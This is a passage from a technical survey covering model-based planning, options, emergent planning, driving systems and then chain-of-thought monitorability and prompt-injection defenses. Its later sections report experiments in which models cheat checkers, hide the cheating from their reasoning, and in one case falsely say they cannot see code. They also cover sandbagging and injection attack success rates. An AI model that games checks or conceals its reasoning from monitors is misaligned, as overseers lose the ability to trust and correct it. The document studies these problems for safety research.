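where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ discounts the future. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of value functions V, if it gives the same result as the environment for every π in Π, every v in V and every state. The larger the two sets, the fewer models qualify, and in the limit only the true environment does. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops a variant, closer to MuZero's training, in which the model must give each policy in the set its true long-run value.

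Suppose a robot stands in a hall with a kitchen on the left and a study on the right. Both rooms are worth 5 under every policy and value function in the two sets, and entering either gives no immediate reward. A model that predicts the study on the left and the kitchen on the right is then value equivalent, although MuZero's policy term would rule it out if the robot had to act differently in the two rooms. Now the owner adds a guardrail that penalizes entering the kitchen while a child is there. The penalty distinguishes the rooms, which no function in V did. When a child is in the kitchen, the planner avoids the right-hand room because the model predicts that it is the kitchen, and the robot goes left into the real kitchen.

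The mistake, like a reasoning shortcut, shows up only when the rules change. A guardrail can't simply be added to a value-equivalent model after training, because the model must have learned to predict the guardrail's penalty.

A similar limit applies to policies. Planning is useful because it can find a better policy than the current one, so the model must evaluate policies that it was not trained on. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He et al., 2023) found that MuZero's model has difficulty doing this, which limits how much planning can improve the policy. MuZero's search reduces the effect of the model's errors by favouring moves to which the learned policy already assigns high probability, because the model is more accurate for those moves. This works well for playing games, but a new planner could not safely use the model as a separate source of knowledge.

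### Options that collapse

Planners can also divide work over time. Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced the standard framework for this in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1999). It uses options, which are reusable pieces of behaviour, such as walking to the door. Each option consists of a set of states where it may start, a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a function β(s) that gives the probability of stopping in state s. A higher-level policy chooses the next option whenever one stops.

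Designers once had to write options by hand. Bacon, Harb and Precup showed in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2017) how to train all the parts on the agent's reward. Their gradient changes the stopping probability of option ω in proportion to

−[ Q(s, ω) − V(s) ]

Q(s, ω) is the value of continuing with the option, and V(s) is the value of choosing afresh. Suppose the best option in a state is worth 10 and another is worth 9.8. If the higher-level policy always picks the best option, V(s) is 10. The bracket, Q(s, ω) − V(s), is then 0 for the best option and −0.2 for the other, so training makes the other more likely to stop and leaves the best one unchanged. It never pushes either stopping probability down. As noisy estimates change which option looks best, stopping becomes more likely for all of them, until each option lasts a single step and the higher-level policy is choosing every action.

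The other common failure is that the agent uses one option for everything. In a fully observed environment, a single policy over basic actions can earn as much reward as any set of options, so maximizing reward doesn't require several. An option that is slightly better early in training can also be chosen more often, improve faster, and widen its lead, as happens with experts in a mixture-of-experts layer.

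Bacon and colleagues countered the first failure by adding a small margin ξ to the bracket. With ξ = 0.5, the values in the example become 0.5 and 0.3, and both options tend to continue. With this margin, two options in the Atari game Seaquest specialized in moving up and moving down. Harb, Bacon and colleagues derived a similar term in *When Waiting Is Not an Option* (2018) from a penalty for switching, on the grounds that deciding takes effort. In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, a system trained without the penalty switched options constantly, while options trained with it tended to stop near intersections. But if the margin is large enough, stopping is never worthwhile, and the system collapses in the other way, with the first option to start running for the whole game.

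Other regularizers give the parts separate objectives. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) trains the stopping function to make an option end in predictable states, regardless of the reward. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (Kamat and Precup, 2020) rewards options for behaving differently from one another. These methods produce longer or more varied options because researchers reward length, predictability or variety, which a hierarchical architecture does not do by itself.

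### Planning without a planner

Training can also produce a planner that nobody designed. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the game in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). The network had no world model, no search procedure and no training target for predicting future states. Yet it solved more levels when given extra steps of computation before its first move, as one would expect of a planner.

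Better play with more computation only suggests planning, since a network might use the time in some other way. Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside such a network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For each square of the maze, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from the network's activity whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. A second probe did the same for the agent's own movements. The probes were much more accurate than ones trained on the visible maze alone, and they became more accurate when the network had time to compute before moving. The decoded plans extended forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network revised routes that turned out to be blocked.

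A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activity. In levels with a short route and a longer one, they added the vector associated with a planned move to the activity at chosen squares. The agent then usually took the longer route, which shows that the plan affects its behaviour.

*Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network sometimes paces in circles before hard decisions, which gives it more time to compute. Later work from the same group traced part of the mechanism. Some channels store the direction in which a box will leave each square. Connections between channels extend the planned paths one square at a time and encode how each move changes a position. The network had thus learned both a planner and part of a world model, and these did not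 correspond to separate modules in its architecture.

This evidence comes from small networks in one game, where plans fit neatly onto a map. It is still enough to show that a system designed without a planner can learn to plan if the network has enough memory and computation and planning raises the reward.

### Driving systems with named modules

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, a self-driving network with named modules for tracking road users, mapping the road, forecasting movements, predicting which areas will be occupied, and planning the car's path. The modules pass learned vectors to one another, so training on a planning loss can adjust all of them. Each module also has its own labelled targets, which keep its role distinct. The researchers trained the tracking and mapping modules first because this made the later joint training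 more stable.

The targets ensure that a module's outputs can be checked against labels, but not that the planner uses those outputs. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined how much planners depend on ego status, which is the car's own speed, acceleration and steering. In nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, the car goes straight in about three quarters of the scenes. A simple network that received only the ego status planned about as accurately on nuScenes as systems with cameras. When a camera-based planner also received the car's speed, a false speed could disrupt its path more than blank camera images did. The planner could therefore rely on the car's speed instead of its perception module's outputs, even if those outputs were accurate.

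*PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a driving system that has such independence by design. Its modules for mapping, forecasting and occupancy run in parallel with the planner and share an encoder with it. Training these modules helps shape the encoder, and developers can then switch them off on the road to save time. When the modules are on, people can inspect their outputs, but the planner does not have to act on what they show.

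Other developers have dropped the intermediate targets. In *Does End-to-End Autonomous Driving Really Need Perception Tasks?* (2024), Li and Cui describe a system that compresses the scene into 16 learned vectors and trains without labels for objects or lanes. On nuScenes it had about half UniAD's collision rate. Its vectors have no assigned meanings, and the planning loss does not require them to represent anything a person would recognise. The low collision rate is weaker evidence of good driving than it seems, because nuScenes compares planned paths with recordings, so the system's mistakes never affect the situations it faces next.

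## Separating a model's reasoning from its answer

Many language models produce an intermediate signal in ordinary text, which people can read, unlike the vectors that pass between the modules of a driving system. A reasoning model writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before it answers. A monitor, usually another language model, can read the chain of thought and look for signs of misbehaviour that the answer alone would not reveal. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour, especially misbehaviour, from what the observer is allowed to see.

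A single network writes both the reasoning and the answer, one token at a time, and a marker in the text shows where the reasoning ends. Fixed code can cut the text at the marker and pass only the answer to the program that computes the reward. This limits what the reward can depend on, but it does not split the network into separate parts for reasoning and answering.

### Why developers compute rewards from the answer alone

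Before reasoning models, people got a chain of thought by asking a chatbot to "think step by step". The working was part of the reply, so it had to be as polite and harmless as any other reply. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect the reasoning to reveal more in models trained to reason. Reinforcement learning does not penalise what these models write in their reasoning, so it gives them no incentive to disguise anything there. Training also favours the reasoning that best helps the model reach a highly rewarded answer, so the text should contain working that the answer depends on.

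The first reason disappears if the reward depends on the reasoning. Training a model directly against a monitor that reads its chain of thought can hide misbehaviour rather than remove it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the ability to monitor reasoning a fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's resulting policy is to avoid "applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains-of-thought" (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

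The policy does not require the reasoning to be a complete record of the model's computation. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4 when multiplying long numbers. A monitor that can fill in this step can still follow the reasoning. Monitoring fails when the text lacks information the monitor needs, or contains it in a form the monitor cannot interpret.

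"Directly" is the important word in OpenAI's policy. Developers still reward and penalise answers, and that pressure can reach the reasoning.

### Two routes from the answer to the reasoning

Let x be the prompt, z the reasoning and y the answer. A model with parameters θ writes z with probability π_θ(z | x) and then y with probability π_θ(y | x, z). Suppose the reward is T(y) − P(y), where T is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and P is a penalty for something undesirable in the answer. The reasoning appears nowhere in the reward, but it does appear in the gradient of the expected reward J:

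∂J/∂θ = E[ (T − P) · ∂ log π_θ(z | x)/∂θ + (T − P) · ∂ log π_θ(y | x, z)/∂θ ]

The term containing π_θ(z | x) makes reasoning more likely if it led to a well-rewarded answer. A model that mentions something in its reasoning is more likely to mention it in its answer. So if P penalises the mention in the answer, training makes the reasoning that led to it less likely.

The term containing π_θ(y | x, z) changes how the model writes answers. But the same parameters θ also produce the reasoning, so a change that stops the model from mentioning something in its answers may also stop it from mentioning it in its reasoning.

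Feedback spillover is a change in a model's chain of thought caused by rewards or penalties applied only to its output. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) named the effect. It calls the spillover conditional when it comes from reinforcing the reasoning behind approved answers, and parametric when it comes from shared parameters.

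As an example of the conditional route, suppose a model always gets the right answer by reading it from a file it was not meant to use. Its reasoning mentions the file half the time. The answer mentions the file 80% of the time when the reasoning does, and 20% of the time when it doesn't. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, minus 0.5 if it mentions the file. The average reward is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after reasoning that mentions the file and 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 after reasoning that doesn't. Training therefore reinforces reasoning that omits the file, even though the model reads the file in both cases and the reward is never computed from the reasoning.

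### Penalising a word in the answer

The group first looked for spillover in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which they trained with reinforcement learning on text puzzles. In one puzzle the model reads descriptions of objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and learns which of them activate a detector. It must then predict whether a new object will do so and briefly explain its answer. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in the answer by

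−min(an, b)

where n is the number of times the word appears, a is the cost of each appearance and b is the maximum penalty. The word also became rarer in the reasoning, and in some runs it disappeared altogether.

Losing a word from the reasoning is harmless if the model still describes what it is doing. Their other experiment was closer to a safety problem. The model had to find the size of the largest island of ones in a grid of ones and zeros, then submit its answer by running a checking program. The researchers had added a random number to the stored answer, so an honest solution could never pass. The model could pass only by changing the program or by reading the answer from a variable called GROUND_TRUTH. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost vanished from the reasoning too, but the model still passed as often as before by reading the answer from that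 variable.

Tomek Korbak, commenting on the note, suggested that a penalty on one word might lower the probability of that word everywhere, which would not work for more complicated kinds of concealment. One experiment partly addresses this concern by using a language model to judge whether the explanations in the output talked about reading the checking program. The judge saw neither the reasoning nor the commands, yet both the output and the reasoning came to mention reading the program less. In one output the trained model wrote that it could not see the program's code, although it read the code in the same turn.

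Rohin Shah objected that the cheat needed little or no reasoning, that the model trained on a single task, and that it could earn the task reward only by cheating. He added that the judge never saw the commands, which made concealment an easy way to avoid the penalty. As the judge's penalty score for the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, the share of tasks solved also fell, by 11 percentage points. Shah thought this could mean that rewards which encourage concealment make a model less competitive, or that the penalty had reduced some of the bad behaviour.

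The reply was a longer run of 40,000 training episodes instead of 10,000. By the end, the penalty score for the reasoning had fallen to 0.05 and the model solved 87% of the tasks, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs. This is only one run, but it is evidence against the loss in performance being permanent. Shah's point about easy cheats is better supported, because it also fits the evidence on harder tasks.

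### Separate models and targeted rewards

The remedy called mind and face gives the two kinds of text to different models. The mind, with parameters φ, writes the reasoning, and the face, with parameters θ, reads it and writes the answer. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo originally proposed the design. Training the pair on the full reward gives

∂J/∂φ = E[ (T − P) · ∂ log π_φ(z | x)/∂φ ]

∂J/∂θ = E[ (T − P) · ∂ log π_θ(y | x, z)/∂θ ]

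The face can now learn to avoid a topic without changing any of the mind's parameters, which removes the parametric route. But P still appears in the mind's gradient, so the conditional route remains. This may be why the early results were mixed. In the experiment that penalised "ground truth", the phrase appeared more often in the reasoning with separate models in only five of ten runs.

Reward targeting closes the conditional route by deleting the penalty from the term that trains the reasoning. For a single model, the update becomes

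E[ T · ∂ log π_θ(z | x)/∂θ + (T − P) · ∂ log π_θ(y | x, z)/∂θ ]

In the file example, reasoning that mentions the file and reasoning that doesn't both lead to correct answers, so both now earn 1 and training doesn't directly favor either. But the penalty still shapes the answers, and if the reasoning and answers are produced by shared parameters, training on the answers can also change the reasoning.

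When developers use both remedies, the mind learns only from the task reward, T. The training code guarantees that the penalty never enters the mind's update, whatever the parameters of the two models. But the reasoning can still change, because T depends on the answers that the face writes, and the penalty has changed the face. If the face now solves more tasks after reading reasoning that leaves out the file, T will train the mind to leave it out.

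Korbak suggested a lighter division, in which one model uses separate vocabularies for reasoning and answers. A single model could also have parallel streams of text.

### Three tests of the remedies

The same group then tested the remedies in three environments, using larger models in two of them. The table lists what the researchers penalised in the answer.

| Task | Model | What the model had to do | What earned a penalty |
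|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Qwen3-8B | Submit an answer that it could reliably find only in the checking program | The word "verifier", or a judge's verdict that the output talked about reading the program |
| Polynomials | Qwen-14B | Factor the derivative of a polynomial of degree 4 to 8 | The fully expanded derivative |
| Hints | Qwen3-4B | Answer a question whose randomly chosen answer appeared only in a hint | A judge's verdict that the output mentioned the hint |

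For each task, the experiments compared training without a penalty, with a penalty, with each remedy alone, and with both remedies, averaging the results over ten runs. The same check scored both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning score was never used in training. If a model kept solving the task while its reasoning passed the check, it was probably doing something the monitor could no longer detect.

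The penalty caused spillover in all three environments. Both remedies together helped in two of them.

| Task | Reasoning after training with the penalty | Reasoning with both remedies | Training reward with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Mentioned reading the program less often, while nearly every answer was correct | No spillover | High |
| Polynomials | No longer contained the expanded derivative | Contained it in most cases where it would have appeared without the penalty | Same as with the penalty alone |
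| Hints | Mentioned the hint much less often, although the model still used it | Mentioned the hint about as often as without a penalty | Close to zero |

The polynomial result is harder to interpret than the other two. The derivative of (x − 1)²(x + 2)², for instance, expands to 4x³ + 6x² − 6x − 4, but the product rule leads to the factored form, 2(x − 1)(x + 2)(2x + 1), without that expansion. The researchers showed the model examples of this shortcut, which it did not use before training. A program that searches for the expanded derivative cannot distinguish a model that conceals the step from one that has learned to do without it. A monitor would need to catch only the concealment.

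With the hints, each remedy alone kept the reasoning informative but reduced the training reward, and combining them reduced it almost to zero. The training reward combines the reward for a correct answer with the penalty for mentioning the hint, so a total near zero could mean that the answers were wrong, or that they were correct but the penalty cancelled the reward. Either way, the training did not achieve its goal of producing correct answers that didn't mention the hint.

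The researchers concluded that developers should not assume training on outputs alone will keep a model's reasoning monitorable. Whenever the output became less suspicious and the task reward rose, the reasoning became less informative. They also want developers who rely on the chain of thought in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, to explain how they dealt with spillover. Their models had at most 14 billion parameters and their tasks were built to make the effect visible, so its size in frontier models is unknown. Korbak expected the effect to shrink as models get larger and receive more training in reasoning.

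### When reward code had access to the reasoning

A developer must also make sure that the reward depends on the answer alone. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three cases in which the reward did not depend on the answer alone. For the largest case, it cites Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview.

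A technical error gave the reward function access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. Nobody noticed the error for a long time, and it also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to a passage that a reader quoted under Redwood's article, the error occurred only in office work, tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

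A different error had already affected Opus 4.6, exposing its reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. An older model, Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed, which Redwood attributes to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid such training.

Redwood speculates that many groups were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. If so, the separation was a convention that each group had to follow, with no shared code to enforce it. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in the earlier models would have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

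One possible check is to read what the reward function receives in 100 random samples. If 8% of samples expose the reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 does is 0.92¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 4,000. If only 0.01% do, the same audit will miss the error about 99% of the time. Redwood's other proposal works better for rare errors because a program can run it on many samples. The program changes the reasoning, leaves the rest of the episode as it was, and computes the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, it depends on the reasoning.

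How much the exposure changed Anthropic's models is uncertain. The best evidence that such exposure matters comes from Google. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which analyses reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a model's work is scored, in a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's thoughts. The run was not part of any released model. The model's reasoning omitted 11.2% of its reward hacks at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% rarer. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the thoughts, the rate at which the model's reasoning mentioned its hacks stayed roughly the same.

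We cannot infer from this how much harm exposure in 8% of episodes does. Redwood's author guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, but doubts that the accidents are the main cause. The models' thinking and output are not sharply separated, and the models sometimes reason in the output, so ordinary training on outputs would also shape their reasoning. If this guess is right, feedback spillover has done more than the accidents to make the reasoning less informative, and fixing the reward code will not be enough.

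Redwood also points out that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring the chain of thought, so protecting it was not one of the company's top priorities. But exposure can affect later models, because developers sometimes begin a new model's training with examples of an older model's reasoning, and the new model could learn to leave out the same things.

### Reasoning that a task requires

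The spillover experiments mostly removed text that the models did not need. A model can copy an answer from a file without writing about it, but if it cannot multiply two long numbers in a single pass through the network, it must write down intermediate results. A penalty that removed those results would also stop it from reaching the correct answer. Earlier evidence, which the spillover researchers accept, suggests that models do not obscure their reasoning when they need it to complete the task. The chain of thought is therefore more reliable for detecting elaborate misbehaviour than for detecting simple cheating.

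OpenAI's 2025 study supports this, since models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. The study used 13 evaluations with 24 environments. Some changed one feature of a task, such as by adding a hint, and tested whether a monitor could find the cause of the model's changed behaviour in its reasoning. Others tested whether the monitor could identify which of a few possible solutions the model had followed, or predict a measurable property of the result, such as reward hacking. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Results were generally good, but monitorability was very low in one evaluation of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user too much.

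Reinforcement learning had little effect on monitorability over two of OpenAI's large training runs, apart from an improvement near the start. In one evaluation the scores did seem to fall late in training. The evaluation tested for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to noise. The evaluation estimates the effect of an intervention as

TE = p₁ − p₀

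where p₁ is how often the behaviour occurs with the intervention and p₀ is how often it occurs without it. By late in training the model had almost stopped sandbagging, so most of the small positive differences were chance. The monitor was being marked down for failing to explain behaviour that had not really occurred. Guan and colleagues now use one part of the samples to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to measure monitorability, and the apparent decline is gone.

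Increasing a model's size can make it harder to monitor, because a larger network does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its thinking can happen without appearing in the text. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can often match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes more computation and sometimes gives slightly worse performance, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Asking a model follow-up questions about what it did also improved monitoring, mainly because its new reasoning revealed more than its new answers.

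A model might also hide its intentions deliberately if it can control what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in early 2026, tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding certain words. The models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, and then kept breaking it.

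Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning reduced it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one small model's score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

These results are reassuring about models of that time, but the test measures how well models follow odd instructions about style. A model that had learned to conceal a goal might be better at leaving out one incriminating fact than at writing without capital letters. OpenAI acknowledged that the test could underestimate or overestimate the relevant ability, and that it did not know why models had so little control over their reasoning or whether that would change.

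### A weakening signal

Later evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they control the chain of thought they write. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing anything down, and some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI regards both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

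The finding about reinforcement learning differs from the result for the small mathematics model, so that result is not a general rule. The finding about unwritten reasoning is a more serious problem for the policy of keeping rewards away from the reasoning. That policy can preserve a model's tendency to write down what it is thinking, but not its need to do so. As models learn to solve harder problems without written working, more of their misbehaviour may require no written reasoning, as is already the case with copying an answer from a file.

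The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, also reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected in May (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the model's system card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models did. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI's explanation is that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors, which the company says it did not intend. The news site The Information had reported that a new technique for improving performance might have made the model's thoughts less transparent,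 which OpenAI disputes. However, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would continue to get harder.

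## Parallel streams inside one model

A reasoning model writes its working and then its answer in a single sequence of text. In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each role its own sequence, called a stream. The user's words, the model's reasoning and its answer run in parallel, so the model can think while it reads and change course when the user interrupts. They argue that the format also makes models more secure and easier to monitor.

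### One row at a time

The streams can be pictured as the columns of a table. Each pass through the network adds one row. Outside software supplies the next token of each input stream, and the network writes a token, or a blank, in each output stream. With H streams, the probability of the whole table is

p(y^(1), …, y^(H)) = Π_h Π_t p_θ( y_t^(h) | y_<t^(1), …, y_<t^(H) )

Here y_t^(h) is the token in row t of stream h, and y_<t^(k) stands for all the tokens of stream k in earlier rows. A mask on the model's attention enforces this. Attention is the operation that brings information from other tokens into the processing of the current one, and the mask is a fixed rule about which tokens it can reach. A token in row t of stream h can read a token in row s of stream k according to

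M[(h, t), (k, s)] = 1 if s < t, and 0 otherwise

The condition depends only on the rows, so a token can attend to earlier rows in every stream. In row 50 of a ten-stream model, a token can attend to 490 tokens from earlier rows, only 49 of them from its own stream. A shortcut that speeds up training also lets tokens attend to lower-numbered streams in the same row, which Su and colleagues consider harmless.

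All the streams use the same parameters. The model distinguishes them by adding a learned vector to each token, with one vector per stream. Positions in each stream also start at zero.

The design guarantees that nothing written in one row can influence an earlier row of any stream, and that every token has a marked source. Software outside the model decides which stream an input token enters, so text in a document cannot get into the system stream by imitating the format of a system message.

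Neither guarantee limits how a stream uses what it reads. The answer stream can read the whole document stream, including any instructions hidden there. Su and colleagues suggest that later designs could make some connections one-way for security. Those designs would also have to block indirect routes, since a planner that cannot read a document can still get its contents from a reasoning stream that can.

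### Injected instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text the model is only meant to process, or a user directly tries to override the system's instructions. To test whether separate streams help models resist these attacks, Su and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 48,000 instruction-following examples. One version of each model received the system prompt, the input and the answer in separate streams, while the other received the same data joined into one sequence. Neither version saw any attacks in training.

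On an indirect-injection test called StruQ-ID, the attack success rate fell from 76.0% to 42.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 80.7% to 41.9% in Qwen3-4B. On Gandalf, where the model must keep a password secret, the rate barely fell, from 97.6% to 96.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 98.8% to 95.7% in Qwen3-4B. Su and colleagues' own results refute their claim that user tokens "structurally cannot override system-level instructions", since about two in five StruQ-ID attacks still succeeded.

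They also attribute the whole gain to the architecture, because they used no adversarial training and started from models without safety training. This rules out some other explanations, but at least two remain.

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of the dataset that Su and colleagues used, and ran the same tests. Their ordinary single-sequence model had special tokens around the instructions and the data, and a prompt that explained which was which. It resisted attacks much better than Su and colleagues' baseline did.

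| Attack success, Qwen2.5-7B | Single sequence (Su) | Streams (Su) | Single sequence with marked roles (Zverev) | ASIDE (Zverev) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ-ID | 76.0% | 42.2% | 60.3% | 34.7% |
| TensorTrust | 75.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% | 44.2% |
| Gandalf | 97.6% | 96.2% | 65.4% | 46.4% |

Compared with the marked baseline, the streams keep about half their advantage on StruQ-ID and nearly none on TensorTrust, and they do far worse on Gandalf. The comparison is rough because the two groups prepared their training data differently, but it suggests that a good part of the measured gain came from comparing the streams with a weak baseline.

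The other explanation is timing. Su and colleagues train the stream model to start its answer after only a few words of input, with a stock phrase such as "Let me start helping you with that." StruQ-ID places the injected instruction after the legitimate data. If the stream model also starts early in the test, it may be well into the requested answer before the injection arrives, whereas the baseline reads everything first. The benefit would still be due to the format, but it would come from the early start and could disappear if the injection came first. Making the stream model wait for the end of the input would show whether timing explains the result.

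### Marking data inside the model

ASIDE keeps a single sequence and marks each token's role in its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the network's input. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, ASIDE groups the numbers into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The word "delete" therefore has a different embedding in a command than in an email supplied as data. The rotation has no learned parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to use it.

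Across six models, ASIDE lowered the average success rate on StruQ-ID from 45.6% to 28.1%. An older method, Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), which adds a learned vector to each token according to its role, did no better on average than the marked baseline. Su and colleagues' stream vector works in much the same way, so it is unlikely to explain much of their result by itself.

The separate position counts may matter more. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that fine-tuned models often identify the system's instructions by the type of task or by how close the text is to the beginning. Changing the position numbers reduced this reliance on shortcuts. In a multi-stream model, every stream starts at position zero, so closeness to the beginning no longer distinguishes system text from user text. Su and colleagues compared several ways of numbering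 positions, but measured instruction following, not resistance to attacks.

Zverev and colleagues have better evidence that their design causes the improvement. When they gave injected text the embeddings of instructions in a trained ASIDE model, without changing the words or the parameters, the model followed the injection almost twice as often. Simple classifiers could also distinguish instructions from data perfectly at ASIDE's first layer, and better than in the other models at later layers. With ISE, the classifiers' accuracy was perfect at first but fell to about the baseline's level in later layers.

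If data is labeled correctly, fixed code guarantees that it is rotated. But some attacks still succeed, which shows that later layers sometimes follow rotated instructions. ASIDE's advantage also varies between models. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) points out that ISE beats ASIDE on direct injection for Qwen3, and proposes annotations that leave the model's weights frozen and can be switched on or off for each request.

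Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, also leave the original parameters alone, and act on attention instead. A language model has many attention heads, each of which gathers a different kind of information. They give each head a few learned gates, which change how strongly it attends to trusted and untrusted text:

attention weight ∝ σ(g) · exp(score)

The score is the head's usual measure of a token's relevance, and σ(g) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on where the text came from. If a user's request and an injected instruction have equal scores, each normally gets half of the head's attention. With gates of 1 and 0.1, the request gets 1/1.1, or 91%, and the injection gets 9%. The gate is a soft mask that never reaches 0, so some information can always get through.

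Training adjusts only 18,432 gate values in GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion parameters. Attackers that improve through repeated attempts reached success rates of up to 97% against the original model, 85% against one fine-tuned to resist injections, and 10% against the gated model. When attackers could see the model's internals, the gates raised the computation needed for a 50% success rate only about threefold. In the same study, fine-tuning the whole model to use ASIDE's rotation left GPT-OSS-20B almost unable to call tools, and it completed only 10% of tasks on a standard test of agents.

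Ignoring injections can also make a model worse at reporting them. In a test with emails, the original model flagged 11.0% of injected instructions and the gated model flagged 3.1%. Most gates reduce attention to untrusted text, but a minority increase it. When Shilov and colleagues switched on only the gates that increase attention, the model flagged 28.2% of the injected instructions and still rarely obeyed them.

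### What the thinking streams reveal

Su and colleagues base their case for monitorability on larger models. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to use ten streams: one for the user's input, one for the answer and eight for thinking. A language model then judged what the thinking streams revealed and what an ordinary Qwen3.5-27B revealed in its chain of thought.

| Measure, 27B model | Ordinary | Streams |
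|---|---|---|
| Reasoning discusses being monitored | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Reasoning discusses it but the answer does not | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Monitor names the type of covert behaviour | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Reasoning raises a concern that the answer omits | 0.06 | 0.44 |

Su and colleagues report improvement on all four measures, although the second fell slightly. The apparently large rise in monitor accuracy is uncertain because the test had only 50 items and the 95% intervals overlap (0.14 to 0.38 and 0.30 to 0.58). The correct label was "deceptive compliance" for 23 of the 50 items, so always giving that label would score 0.46, slightly more than the monitor that read the streams scored.

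The last row shows a clearer difference, but its meaning is uncertain. The scenarios are everyday questions with a hidden risk, such as one about extreme dieting. The score counts concerns that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer, so a model that raises a concern in its reasoning and also warns the user gets no credit. The ordinary model's 0.06 could mean that it overlooked the risks or mentioned them in its answers, and the stream model's score could rise because its answers became less helpful.

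This experiment also lacks the control that the security experiment had. Su and colleagues compared the stream model with the original Qwen3.5-27B, not with a version trained on the same conversations in a single sequence. Those conversations came from versions of Claude Opus and were full of doubts and asides, so a model trained to imitate them would probably voice more concerns in any format.

### Where the roles come from

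The thinking streams have distinct roles because the training data assigned those roles. Claude wrote 3,864 conversations as ten-column tables, including one column each for analysis, scepticism, intuition, relationships, curiosity, free association, instinct and synthesis. Fine-tuning then trained the model to predict the next token in each column. This objective specifies what each stream should contain, which a loss on final answers alone would not. Concept labels play much the same role in a concept bottleneck. Su and colleagues do not think these particular roles matter, and suggest that with better data a model could fill its streams as needed.

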